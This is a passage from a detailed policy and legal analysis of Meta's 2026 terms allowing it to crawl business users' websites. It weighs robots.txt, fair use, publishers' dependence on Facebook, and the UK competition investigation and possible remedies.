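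These gaps would have made the licence much less useful for copying whole websites without checking their contents. They would have been little help to a newspaper whose staff write most of its articles, because the newspaper would still have licensed its own reporting, which is probably the part Meta could not get elsewhere.

### Robots.txt against the contract

Experts cited by Nieman Lab, in a passage that Heer quoted, warned that even the revised terms could supersede robots.txt. US law gives this view some support. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed a technical barrier. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A website owner who has agreed by contract to allow crawling cannot rely on robots.txt alone to prevent it.

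Publishers might reply that a specific refusal should outweigh a general permission. Lawyers use a similar rule, but mainly to reconcile conflicting clauses within a contract, and robots.txt is not part of the contract. The file would be more useful as evidence of what the publisher had agreed to. A newspaper that blocks Meta-ExternalAgent names the crawler in the file, and Meta's software reads the file when it visits the site. Meta would have to argue that the newspaper, by posting on Facebook, had consented to the same crawling it was refusing in robots.txt.

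A publisher could also update its robots.txt file after the terms took effect and tell Meta that it was withdrawing any permission. Owners can usually withdraw a licence that they gave without getting anything in return. Meta would presumably answer that it had let the publisher use Facebook and Instagram in exchange.

In the EU, a reservation stops a company from relying on the mining rule, but it does not cancel a licence the owner has granted. An EU court might still require very clear wording before finding that a standard contract had overridden a legally effective reservation. To remove the doubt, Norwegian publishers demanded that Meta promise in the terms to respect their reservations.

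Meta responded that it had no plans to use the terms as a legal basis for ignoring robots.txt, according to the Ars Technica article that Slashdot quoted. A spokesperson also told Nieman Lab that website owners could "still manage how their content is accessed" with the file. After Meta revised the terms, Daniel Roberts, another spokesperson, said that owners could use the file "to signal their preferences". The earlier statement implies that the file controls what Meta does, while Roberts' wording leaves open whether Meta will comply, though he may have just been describing how robots.txt works.

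Such statements can still matter in court. If a publisher kept its business account because Meta had said robots.txt would continue to work, a judge might not let Meta claim later that the contract overrode the file. This protection would be limited, because Meta saying it has no plans to do something is not a promise never to do it, and Meta could announce a new policy for future visits. Many contracts also state that they replace anything the parties said elsewhere, which makes outside assurances harder to use.

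Meta knows from its own lawsuits how much the text of its terms can matter. It has relied on them for years to deter companies from scraping its platforms, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*. In 2024 it lost a case against the data company Bright Data because a judge found that the terms, as written, did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. A publisher relying on Meta's assurances about robots.txt would be asking a court to look beyond the text of the crawling terms.

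In the US, a contract with a valid licence would probably prevail over robots.txt if there were nothing else to consider. Publishers' best counterargument is based on Meta's public statements.

### Whether asking for permission concedes that Meta needs it

In a statement that Ortutay and Ciobanu reported, Maria Pallante of the Association of American Publishers said that by proposing the terms, Meta was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required" to use creative works to develop its products. If she is right, Meta undermined its own claim to fair use.

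US law does not generally treat a request for permission as an admission that permission was needed. The rap group 2 Live Crew asked for a licence to parody Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", was refused and released the parody anyway. In 1994 the Supreme Court said that the request did not count against fair use, because the group might have been trying to avoid a lawsuit. Meta could make the same argument about its terms.

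Meta could also say that it wanted permission for other things, such as collecting product information. Creating test accounts may conflict with a website's own rules even where copyright does not prevent it. Pachal (2026), in *Meta's scraping fight shows nobody has set the rules for AI agents*, doubted that Meta had used an update to its terms to quietly reverse its position on the most important legal question about AI and media. That seems right, and it makes the terms poor evidence of what Meta believes about fair use.

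The association has a better argument about the market for licences. In April 2025 it filed a brief supporting authors who were suing Meta and disputed the company's claim that there was no way to license such works for training, according to Publishers Weekly's *AAP Files Amicus Brief in Meta AI Copyright Case* (2025). Publishers could now point out that Meta tried to get permission from a vast number of websites at once, and that in December 2025 it announced paid agreements to use content from CNN, Fox News, Le Monde and others in its chatbot. Both facts make it harder for Meta to say that asking for permission is impractical.

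Judges disagree about how much this matters. Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees for training as harm to the authors, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who decided the ROSS case before it went to appeal, did count the potential market for AI training data. Under his approach, evidence that Meta can and does obtain licences would help publishers. The October terms would still be weaker evidence than the paid agreements, because they show that Meta could ask for permission on a large scale but not that any publisher would willingly give it for free.

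## Whether publishers could refuse

On 4 November, the day before Meta cancelled its November date, the NMA's chief executive, Theo Bamber, said the company was "holding news publishers over a barrel". His main point was that publishers had no real choice about the terms, whatever Meta meant to do with their articles. Brooker (2026), in *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief*, reported the remark along with Bamber's complaint that Meta was demanding content to train its AI products. That complaint was too strong, because Meta had deleted the word "train" almost three weeks earlier.

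The argument that accepting the terms would not have been a free choice has two premises: a publisher could refuse only by leaving Meta's platforms, and leaving would do most publishers too much harm. Both premises are open to doubt. Even if they are true, the conclusion needs some defence, since people often choose freely between two options they dislike.

### Refusing without leaving

Meta told business users who disagreed with the terms to stop using its products for business. The News/Media Alliance complained to Zuckerberg that, short of doing so, publishers would have "no way to decline this". According to *Norske mediehus vant frem mot Meta i retten* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026), the Norwegian media association MBL also saw the choice as accepting the terms or deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts. Both groups were campaigning against Meta, but the contract supports their description.

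In practice, publishers could already block Meta's AI crawler. In the summer of 2025, Digiday's *Media Briefing* checked the robots.txt files of the Guardian, the Washington Post, the Financial Times, the New York Times and News UK, and found that all of them blocked it. Publishers feared that fully blocking Google's AI crawler would damage their search rankings, but they saw "no such catch" with Meta's, which a newspaper could block while still running its Facebook page.

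The News/Media Alliance argued that blocking Meta's training crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, would not be enough under the new terms. It said that publishers generally have to admit the advertising crawler, Meta-ExternalAds, for their adverts to work, and that the terms did not restrict what Meta could do with the pages that crawler collected. Meta might therefore use it to collect the same articles a newspaper had blocked from the training crawler. The Alliance did not explain which advertising functions would fail, but its claim is plausible because Meta has good reason to check the page an advert leads to. The problem would be smaller for a newspaper that never advertises on Meta's platforms.

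Publishers could also object in writing and keep posting. In its letter, the Alliance said that its members "do not consent" to the terms and reserved their legal rights. Such an objection would have been a weak defence for a newspaper that kept posting, because Meta treated continued use as acceptance.

A large publisher might have negotiated. *Publisher groups challenge Meta scraping terms ahead of Oct. 30 deadline* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Alex Springer, technical lead at the SPUR Coalition, a publishers' group, advised companies to talk to their Meta account managers before the deadline. A village weekly newspaper is unlikely to have an account manager. The Alliance pointed out that Meta had not confirmed that the new terms would leave existing agreements unchanged, so even publishers with their own contracts were uncertain whether those contracts would still apply.

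The first premise is therefore correct about the contract, which offered no opt-out, but less convincing about what would have happened in practice if Meta had kept its promise about robots.txt.

### How much publishers depend on Facebook

Facebook sends publishers far fewer readers than it used to. The trade magazine Press Gazette reported that the news sites in its analysis received 1.5 billion visits from Facebook in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but only 474.6 million in July 2025. In between, Meta deliberately favoured users' posts over publishers' pages. Social media supplied 12.99% of news sites' traffic that July, down from 17.28%. Facebook is still the largest social source, so it may bring an average site about a tenth of its visits.

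Most of the fall in Facebook referrals came before 2025. Majid (2024), in *Facebook's referral traffic for publishers down 50% in 12 months*, described one of the steepest declines, and monthly referrals reached a low of 368.6 million in December 2024. In January 2025 Facebook began showing users more news and politics again. Its referrals to publishers rose 9% worldwide and 23% in the United States in the year to November 2025, according to a later article in Press Gazette, but were still 43% below their May 2023 level. Even so, in an industry survey covered in the same article, the share of respondents planning to put less effort into Facebook in 2026 was 23 percentage points higher than the share planning to put in more.

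These figures suggest that publishers could leave more easily than in 2020, but they have also been losing readers from elsewhere. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reported a 40% fall in visits from Google Search in a year. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, charted a 30% drop in US visits to top news sites, from about 68 million in November 2024, the month of a presidential election, to 47.6 million in August 2026. Small publishers have lost the most search traffic, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). A local site in this position has more reason to keep its Facebook readers, even if Facebook sends it no more of them than before.

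The referral figures also leave out some of the pages readers open after they arrive. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) puts internal traffic, meaning page views that come from another page on the same site, at about 41% of the total for news and media sites. If someone arrives from Facebook and then opens two more stories, the site records one page view from Facebook and two internal ones. Without the Facebook link, the site might not have had any of the three.

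Referrals also indicate little about how much publishers rely on Meta for subscriptions. A newspaper can use adverts on Facebook and Instagram to find people who resemble its existing subscribers, and may earn more from a few hundred new subscribers than from many thousands of casual visits. Publishers seldom disclose how many subscribers they gain this way, so this reliance is hard to measure.

Canada offers some evidence of what happens when news disappears from Meta's platforms. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news there in response to a law that would have made it pay publishers. *When Journalism is Turned Off*, by Parker, Park and colleagues, found that six months later about a third of Canadians still said they used Facebook or Instagram for political and current affairs information. Many readers had evidently not followed the news outlets off the platforms. *Local journalism needs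 your support*, an appeal by the Bowen Island Undercurrent, a local newspaper in British Columbia, calls the ban "a blow" that wiped out the paper's Facebook page and the stories islanders shared in a community group. But the paper's newsletter became much more popular, and the paper now sends it out twice a week.

The ban was harsher than a voluntary departure would be, because it also stopped readers from sharing news links. When a newspaper closes its own Facebook page, its readers can still post its stories.

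Leaving would therefore be expensive for many publishers, but they would survive it. The second premise is strongest for publishers that sell subscriptions through Meta's adverts and for small local sites with few other ways to reach readers. It is doubtful that these make up "most" publishers. But a publisher that could survive leaving would still accept bad terms if it expected to lose more by leaving than by accepting.

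### Two newspapers that decided to leave

Ponsford (2026) reported in *Publishers urged to delete Facebook and Instagram accounts over T&Cs change* that, by 19 October, people were urging publishers to delete their accounts before the terms took effect. Brooker named two publishers that had announced they would leave.

Fjell-Ljom, a weekly newspaper in the Norwegian town of Røros, said it would permanently delete its Facebook page on 1 January 2027. *Norsk tidning lämnar Facebook efter Metas nya villkor* (2026), published by the Swedish journalists' magazine Journalisten, describes it as the first newspaper in the Nordic countries to do so after Meta changed its terms. *Fjell-Ljom sletter Facebook-siden* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that, besides the new terms, the newspaper objected to what it saw as arbitrary censorship and feared that Meta's data collection could endanger confidential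 sources. Its editor, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, mentioned two other Norwegian newspapers whose journalism had been removed and whose journalists' private accounts had been blocked. She called the decision a choice about publishing values. The newspaper didn't estimate how many readers or how much income it would lose, but said it would concentrate on its website, newsletter and print edition, and invited readers to move their debates to its own comment sections.

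The other was McKinley Park News, which covers a Chicago neighbourhood. Its editor, Justin Kerr, announced the decision on the site on 21 October in *Our Local News Is Leaving Facebook, Instagram and Meta*. He objected that Meta would be able to scrape a website entirely separate from its services and send AI bots among the site's members. He also called the dispute "yet another distraction" from reporting. He seems to have seen a commercial opportunity too, since the site carried a classified advert, under its own logo, offering "AI Training Data" for sale.

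Kerr kept McKinley Park News on Facebook and Instagram. On 17 November he wrote in the site's article *Meta Blinks on Terms, So We Won’t Leave (Yet)* that he had been preparing to remove it from both platforms when Meta paused the terms. That left only one of the two departures Brooker had reported, and that one had several causes besides the terms.

Almost no publishers left, and this may be because almost none were able to, but the deadline also never arrived. Meta moved it twice, and publishers had good reason to wait for the courts and regulators before giving up followers they had spent years gathering. Kerr's reversal shows that at least one small publisher was ready to leave because of the terms and preferred to stay if they didn't apply.

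### What Meta pays for news

Meta has paid publishers before. In 2019 it agreed three-year deals with US publishers for a news section on Facebook, and in 2022 it told them it would not continue the payments, as Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported. Publishers could still post to Facebook unpaid. MediaPost's *Meta Will Stop Paying Publishers For News On Facebook, Reports Say* gives the reported payments as more than $20 million for the New York Times, over $10 million for the Wall Street Journal and over $3 million for CNN.

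Meta was late to start paying for news in AI. By the summer of 2025 it had fewer AI licences than any other large platform, according to Digiday, and its only one was with Reuters. It then told publishers at an industry workshop that its new AI leadership saw this differently. One executive there understood Meta to be saying that "AI runs on good content". In December Meta announced the agreements with CNN, Fox News, Le Monde and others.

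Under these agreements, publishers supply current reporting that the Meta AI chatbot can use to answer questions, with links to the full articles. Digital Watch's *Real-time journalism becomes central to Meta AI strategy* describes this as a change of course for Meta, which had ended most of its payments to publishers, and notes that the company signalled more deals. Meta did not publish the prices. As a rough comparison, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year for AI use of its content.

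The News/Media Alliance cited a much larger figure, an academic estimate that Meta owes US publishers $1.9 billion a year, excluding AI. This is an estimate of what Meta should pay for news, which is very different from what it has offered. The prices of actual deals are a better guide to what a publisher could lose.

The first October text would have given Meta free permission to "provide" its products with publishers' content, a kind of use it had recently started paying for. A senior publishing figure told Digiday that free scraping rights could raise questions about Meta's existing paid agreements, as Abu-Fadel reported. When a contract came up for renewal, Meta could have pointed out that it already had permission to use the articles. It might still have paid for extras such as a reliable feed or early access, but the permission itself would have been worth much less.

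According to the Alliance's letter, publishers that accepted the terms would also have had to indemnify Meta, which means covering its losses if someone else sued over the content. If a freelancer sued Meta over a photograph from a newspaper's website, Meta could have tried to recover the cost from the newspaper.

### A bargaining example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Meta would gain $500,000 a year from using a regional newspaper's articles for AI. The newspaper expects to lose $100,000 a year from this use, because some readers will get their answers from the chatbot and stop visiting. Any annual fee between those two amounts leaves both sides better off. If they split the gain equally, Meta pays $300,000. The newspaper's Facebook and Instagram accounts bring in another $250,000 a year.

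| What the newspaper does | Income from accounts | Fee from Meta | Loss of readers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its accounts and gives no licence | $250,000 | $0 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Keeps its accounts and sells a licence | $250,000 | $300,000 | −$100,000 | $450,000 |
| Accepts the new terms | $250,000 | $0 | −$100,000 | $150,000 |
| Leaves and sells nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Leaves and sells a licence at the same price | $0 | $300,000 | −$100,000 | $200,000 |

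Before the terms, the newspaper had bargaining power because it could turn down a poor offer and still have $250,000. If the terms took effect and Meta could enforce them in full, the first two rows would disappear. The newspaper would then have $150,000 if it accepted, which is worse than its old position but better than leaving with nothing.

The newspaper would do better by leaving if it could be sure of selling a licence afterwards for $300,000. But that price depends on what other publishers do. If rival newspapers covering the same region accepted the terms, Meta would already have most of the local news for free, and this newspaper's articles might add only $150,000 in value. An equal split would then give a fee of $125,000, of which the newspaper would keep just $25,000 after the loss of readers, so it too would accept the terms. Each publisher that accepted would make it harder for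 the next one to refuse.

In the example, the newspaper would refuse and close its accounts if they brought in only $50,000, because accepting would leave it $50,000 worse off. Most small publishers would never have received an offer from Meta, so they would have lost the $100,000 and perhaps future opportunities, but not a $300,000 fee. The fee would also be lower in the United States if Meta expected to win on fair use, because it would then need a licence less.

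A publisher that accepted the terms could still sell licences to other AI companies, since Meta did not ask for exclusive rights. But those companies might well object to paying for something Meta was getting free.

### The case for Meta

Meta charges nothing for a Facebook page, and a company that offers a free service can normally decide what it wants in return. Meta said that publishers "voluntarily share content, free of charge" because they gain traffic, audiences and advertising revenue when it opposed a proposed Australian law meant to make platforms pay for news, according to AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026). On this view, crawling was a condition of using the free service, and a publisher that found the condition unacceptable could leave.

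This argument has some merit. The News/Media Alliance wrote that publishers would be giving up their journalism "under duress", but courts in England and the US rarely find duress when a company merely refuses to deal except on its own terms. The argument is weaker against publishers that built up their audiences under the old terms, because they cannot move their Facebook followers to another service and Meta gave them less than a month's notice of the original date. Meta's description of the benefits also supports Bamber's position, because the more traffic and revenue publishers get from its platforms, the more they would lose by leaving. Competition law governs whether a company with Meta's market power may use it in this way.

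Meta could also say that news publishers are a small minority of its business users. A shop gains from accurate listings and has little reason to protect the text of its product pages. Springer thought the wording might be "tone-deaf overreach" by Meta's advertising business rather than a deliberate attempt to take publishers' content. But he questioned the timing, because the release of Meta's AI agent Muse had quickly increased bot traffic.

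Meta's best answer to Bamber is its promise that its crawlers would obey robots.txt. If they did, the newspaper could still choose the first row of the table and keep both its accounts and its $250,000. But if Meta could rely on the contract to override the file, or reuse pages from the advertising crawler that publishers have to admit, then Bamber was largely right about any publisher that could not afford to leave. Because Meta kept the promise out of the terms, publishers bore that risk.

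The News/Media Alliance proposed a separate opt-in for crawling, so that publishers would not have to agree to it to use Meta's business products. Newspapers could have declined and kept their pages. Shops that wanted accurate listings could still have agreed, so Meta would have lost very little of the product information it said it wanted.

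## The UK case and the call for government backing

On 30 October 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing its market power by imposing unfair terms on the businesses that use its platforms. It has not found that Meta broke the law. On 4 November the NMA, whose complaint had helped start the case, asked ministers to support the regulator publicly.

### Dominance and abuse

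Chapter II of the Competition Act 1998 prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position in a market if this may affect trade within the UK. Dominance alone is legal, so the CMA has to establish first that Meta is dominant and then that its terms are an abuse of that position.

A dominant company has enough market power to act largely independently of its rivals and customers. To test for this, the CMA has to define a market, usually by asking where customers would go if the product became slightly more expensive. A Facebook page is free, so the CMA might instead ask what newspapers would do if Meta made pages slightly worse, for example by showing newspapers' posts to fewer followers. If many newspapers would put their effort into TikTok or YouTube instead, those services probably belong in the same market, which makes Meta's share smaller.

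Courts generally presume that a company with more than half of a market is dominant, and UK guidance treats dominance as unlikely below 40%. In a 2020 study the CMA found that Facebook, including Instagram, took more than half of UK spending on display advertising, which covers banners and videos but not search adverts. The figure predates much of TikTok's growth. In November 2025 a US judge rejected the government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in personal social networking, largely because of competition from TikTok and YouTube. The ruling does not bind the CMA and did not concern services for businesses, but Meta will presumably cite it.

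Meta could also point out that Facebook brings an average news site only about a tenth of its visits. This would not settle whether Meta is dominant, because dominance is assessed within the market for a particular service. A newspaper can get most of its readers from Google and still have no good substitute for Meta when it wants to advertise to people who resemble its subscribers.

If Meta is dominant, the CMA has to decide whether the terms are an abuse. Many abuse cases involve excluding rivals, such as when a dominant company sells below cost until a smaller one closes. Others concern exploitative abuse, which harms customers or suppliers directly through excessive prices or unfair terms, and the regulator does not have to show that any rival lost business. Chapter II gives "unfair trading conditions" as an example of abuse, and the CMA used the same phrase when it announced the case.

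Meta's terms might also exclude rivals, because an AI company that pays for news would be at a disadvantage against one that gets it free. The News/Media Alliance complained that Meta could use journalism to develop products that compete with publishers for readers and advertisers.

The CMA has investigated a similar issue before. According to its *Meta Final Commitments Decision*, it suspected Meta of using advertisers' data to develop and improve Facebook Marketplace, Meta's classified adverts service. Some of those advertisers competed with Marketplace. The CMA closed the case in 2023 without deciding whether Meta had broken the law, after Meta promised to let these competitors opt out of this use of their data.

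Courts often judge whether a term is unfair by asking if it goes further than the company's legitimate purpose requires, though there is no set formula. A European case from 1974 is unusually similar to the publishers' complaint. SABAM, a Belgian society that collected royalties for songwriters, required its members to transfer all their present and future copyrights to it. The European Court of Justice held that such a sweeping demand could be an unfair condition if it exceeded what the society needed to do its job. Meta asked for less than SABAM did, because publishers would have kept their copyright. However, SABAM paid its members royalties, while publishers would have received only continued use of Meta's platforms.

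The words "any content" are Meta's biggest problem on this test, because they covered far more than the product information Meta said it wanted. If the CMA accepts that Meta would have honoured robots.txt, then Meta would have taken much less from publishers than the terms allowed. But the CMA could fairly ask why a dominant company left such an important safeguard out of the contract.

### The German Facebook case

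The best-known case about unfair terms on a social network also involved Meta, then called Facebook. In February 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered the company to change its terms for ordinary users. People who wanted an account had to let Facebook collect data about them from WhatsApp, Instagram and other companies' websites, and combine it with their Facebook profiles. A website with a Like button could send data about visitors to Facebook even if they never clicked the button.

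The authority found that Facebook had more than 95% of the daily users of social networks in Germany. It considered the terms exploitative because people had to accept all of this collection or do without Facebook.

Facebook appealed, and a court in Düsseldorf referred questions about EU law to the Court of Justice, which answered them on 4 July 2023. The Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider a breach of data protection law when judging whether a dominant company's terms are abusive, provided it consults the data protection regulators. It also held that people can give valid consent to a dominant platform, but that the platform's dominance matters in deciding whether they consented freely. Users must be able to keep using the service while refusing uses of their data that it does not need. If necessary, the company may charge "an appropriate fee" for a version of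 the service without those data uses.

The court left the German courts to decide whether Facebook had abused its position. They never gave a final ruling, because Meta withdrew its appeal in October 2024 after agreeing to give users more control over how it combined their data. The German authority's order then became final, more than eight years after the authority had opened the case.

The October 2026 terms resemble the ones in Germany. Under both, account holders had to let Meta collect material from elsewhere on the web or give up their accounts. If the principle applied to publishers, Meta would have to let a newspaper refuse crawling and keep its page.

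The Court of Justice's ruling does not apply directly to publishers, because it interpreted the EU's data protection law, under which consent is valid only if a person gives it freely. Copyright law has no equivalent rule, and a licence can be valid even if the owner had poor alternatives. Data protection rules also exist to protect individuals, whereas publishers are businesses, which courts usually expect to protect their own interests.

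A 2020 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice in the same dispute might help publishers more. The court let the authority enforce its order while the appeal continued, and it treated users' lack of choice as the central problem, whether or not Facebook had broken data protection law. This reasoning suits publishers well, but the court was applying German competition law.

Neither ruling is binding in the UK. British courts may take account of Court of Justice judgments given since the end of 2020 but do not have to follow them. In competition cases they are normally expected to stay consistent with the Court's earlier decisions, so the 1974 ruling on SABAM may carry more weight in a British court than the 2023 ruling on Facebook.

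The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal has shown some willingness to hear arguments about exploitation. In 2024 it allowed a class action on behalf of UK Facebook users to proceed. The claimant argues that Meta unfairly required users to give up data in order to use Facebook. In October 2025 the tribunal ruled that Apple had charged app developers excessive and unfair commissions, a decision Apple said it would appeal. The Apple case was about prices, but it shows that the tribunal will protect businesses as well as consumers from a dominant platform.

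### From the Lords hearing to the investigation

In July 2026 Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, wrote to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee offering to appear before it in the autumn to discuss digital markets. The hearing took place on 20 October, five days after Nieman Lab's first report on Meta's terms.

Baroness Fleet, a Conservative peer who used to edit the Evening Standard, told the CMA's executives that the terms would affect "almost every UK news publisher". She called them "clearly uncompetitive leverage" of Meta's position. Will Hayter, who runs the CMA's work on digital markets, said only that this was "very much the complaint" publishers were making. Cardell said the CMA shared the concerns "at face value" but needed to understand the terms better. The CMA had written to Meta for information the day before, and Hayter was due to meet the company the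 day after.

*UK competition watchdog 'very alive' to risks from sweeping Meta scraping change* (Tobitt, 2026) reported the hearing and said the CMA could not formally stop the changes because it had not given Meta strategic market status. This was too pessimistic, because the CMA needs that status for its newer powers over digital markets but not for the 1998 Act, which applies to any dominant company. The CMA turned to that Act ten days later.

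By then it had complaints from two groups. The NMA represented news publishers, while the Movement for an Open Web, which had filed complaints in London and Brussels, was also concerned about other businesses and advertisers. The Movement asked both regulators to suspend the terms before 30 October, according to *Publishers, advertisers ask EU and U.K. regulators to suspend Meta terms* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

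The investigation that followed covers more than the October revisions. The CMA says on its case page, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026), that it will assess Meta's "existing commercial terms, or revisions to those terms". Rijo (2026) noted this wider scope in *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*. Abandoning the revisions would therefore not automatically end the case, though it would remove the main reason for it.

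How much the existing terms matter depends on which contracts the CMA means. It refers to the terms for "businesses using its platforms and services", which could include the Self-Serve Ad Terms. According to Southern, those terms already allow Meta to crawl advertisers' websites. If the CMA means only the Meta Commercial Terms, it will find less to object to, because the version in force covers what businesses post on Meta's platforms.

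The CMA named Meta Platforms, Facebook UK and Facebook Ireland as the companies under investigation and said it might add others in the group. It plans to gather information quickly from Meta and affected businesses until January 2027, but calls the dates indicative. It has not said when it will decide the case.

After this first stage, the CMA can close the case. If it provisionally concludes that Meta has broken the law, it can issue a statement of objections, which sets out its concerns, and Meta can respond before the final decision. The CMA can also accept binding promises from a company instead of deciding whether the company broke the law, and it did this in the Marketplace case. In the crawling case, Meta might promise to make crawling optional or to respect robots.txt.

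If the CMA finds an abuse, it can order Meta to stop and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be around $20 billion, but regulators rarely fine companies near the maximum.

The CMA can impose interim measures before it reaches a final decision. These are temporary orders to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest. The CMA has rarely used this power, and it announced no interim measures when it opened the case. Publishers would have had a strong argument for them if the new terms had been about to take effect. While Meta is holding the terms back, the CMA would struggle to show that it needs to act urgently.

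The CMA has also asked Meta about Meta One, a new subscription for businesses. The Federation of Small Businesses is worried about the effect on small firms that post outside links on Facebook and Instagram without paying for it. The CMA is keeping this out of the investigation and has not decided whether to take formal action. The subscription could also matter to small publishers, since many use Facebook mainly to post links to their own articles.

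### Why the CMA used the 1998 Act

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 seems a more obvious law to use against Meta. It lets the CMA give a large technology company strategic market status (SMS) and then set rules for how it must behave. To be eligible, a company needs a turnover of more than £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, according to *The UK digital markets regime in action*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys. The CMA must also find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power in a particular digital activity, and a position of strategic significance.

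Meta easily passes the turnover test, but the CMA has not designated it. The CMA said that this left it with "limited powers" under the new regime and that it had chosen the 1998 Act so that it could investigate urgently. It can use the older law against Meta straight away, but that law is harder to use in other respects.

| | Competition Act 1998 | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 |
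|---|---|---|
| What the CMA must show first | Dominance in a defined market | Substantial, entrenched market power and strategic significance in a digital activity |
| What it can do next | Stop and punish an abuse | Set rules for future behaviour |
| Highest fine | 10% of worldwide turnover | 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking a rule |
| How the tribunal reviews the decision | Full appeal on facts and law | Mostly limited to whether the CMA acted lawfully |
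| Can the CMA use its main powers against Meta now? | Yes | Not without designating it |

Having to define a market could be especially awkward in Meta's case, because it could lead to months of argument about whether a newspaper's Facebook page competes with its TikTok account. Defining a market often means drawing "arbitrary bright lines", according to the draft guidance on the new regime. In its response to the draft, the News Media Association welcomed the fact that designation does not require a market definition.

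The CMA's board will consider the next candidates for SMS in spring 2027, but the CMA has not said that Meta will be among them. Even if the board chose Meta, designation would take time, because the CMA has up to nine months for each investigation and must consult on its proposed decision. It reached the consultation stage with Microsoft's business software in October 2026, when it published its *Proposed decision* (2026). It had told the Lords committee to expect a final decision in February.

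The CMA took about 17 months to go from investigating Google to imposing its first rules on publishers' content. It began investigating Google's search services in January 2025, designated the company that October and imposed the rules in June 2026. If the CMA began an investigation of Meta in April 2027 and worked at the same speed, similar rules would arrive around September 2028. It could save some time by drafting them before designation, but it could not have had them ready for a deadline in October or November 2026.

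### What rules like Google's would change

The CMA calls its rules for designated companies conduct requirements. The first, issued on 3 June 2026, deals with a problem much like the one publishers saw in Meta's terms. Google shows AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its search results, and publishers had no practical way to keep their articles out of the summaries without damaging their position in search.

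Google must now let publishers opt out both of AI Overviews and of having their material used to train or fine-tune its models, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*. When publishers' content appears in AI results, Google must credit it clearly and include an easy-to-see link. It must also give publishers data on how users engage with their material in AI features.

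A similar rule for Meta could let a newspaper keep its Facebook page while refusing AI training, AI answers or both. It could also turn Meta's assurance about robots.txt into a legal duty. The newspaper would then no longer have to guess whether a court would let the contract override robots.txt, and the CMA could fine Meta for breaching that duty.

The CMA would have to define Meta's designated activity carefully. A designation for social media would clearly cover the terms on which businesses use Facebook and Instagram, but it might not cover everything Meta does with the content, especially in a chatbot that people can use outside those services. When the CMA designated Google's search services, it included AI Overviews but left out Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant.

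The Google rule does not require payment either. Cardell told the Lords committee that publishers' new controls should strengthen their negotiating position with Google. She said the CMA was ready to consider further measures, including on payment, if the controls did not lead to "a fair exchange of value". The News Media Association had already warned that delaying a rule on fair terms could leave publishers with too little bargaining power.

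An enforceable opt-out would have solved more of the problem in Meta's case, because the regional newspaper in the earlier example could have kept its accounts and held out for a fee. A small weekly might still receive no offer. The 2024 Act's last resort for such disputes is the final offer mechanism, in which each side proposes a payment and the CMA chooses one. The CMA can use it only after a designated company has broken a conduct requirement to trade on fair and reasonable terms, so its use against Meta is a long way off.

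### The NMA's request to ministers

The News Media Association (NMA) was asking for Facebook's designation before the dispute over the October terms. In its policy statement, *Digital Markets*, the NMA says that Facebook should be designated next because of its role in distributing news, and that the government should give the CMA its "full political backing". Theo Bamber told ministers to stop "dithering" over digital markets soon after becoming the NMA's chief executive in April 2026, according to InPublishing's *New NMA CEO calls on Ministers to stop ‘dithering’ over digital markets*.

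On 4 November, Bamber applied this demand to Meta's terms and complained that Meta had publishers "over a barrel". He considered the CMA the best-placed regulator in the world to make Meta change course. But he told Brooker that a government that asks its regulator to take on the world's most powerful companies needs to be "very public and full-throated" in supporting it.

His worry about political support is understandable. In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair with an interim chair who had once headed Amazon's UK business. That May it issued a strategic steer, a statement of priorities that the CMA must consider but need not follow. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Update* (2026) describes the regulator as more "pro-growth" and "pro-investment" afterwards, and less inclined to intervene in global mergers.

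The News Media Association (NMA) was encouraged by the same steer. In its *Government Expects CMA To Use DMCC Act Tools* (2025), Bamber's predecessor, Owen Meredith, said ministers clearly expected the CMA to use all its powers, including the new ones over digital markets. Both readings are reasonable, since the government wanted the CMA to promote growth and to deal with weak competition. However, the two aims may conflict when the CMA decides whether to confront Meta.

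Publishers also feared pressure from Washington. When the CMA designated Google in October 2025, the News Media Association urged the British government to keep resisting pressure from the US president, in *NMA Responds To CMA Designation Of Google Search* (2025). Two months earlier, Donald Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. The CMA cannot negotiate over tariffs, so if its decisions might provoke them, it benefits from knowing that ministers will not give way.

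According to the NMA, the government's 2026 Local Media Action Plan supported the CMA's use of its new powers against Google. Bamber was in effect asking ministers to back the CMA over Meta too.

His request doesn't quite fit the investigation. Brooker reported that the NMA wanted the government to support the CMA in using the 2024 Act against Meta's terms, but the CMA had opened its case under the 1998 Act because Meta had no SMS. Ministers cannot grant that status themselves. Their support could help the CMA if it decides to designate Meta, and they could make sure the regulator has enough staff and money for a long case.

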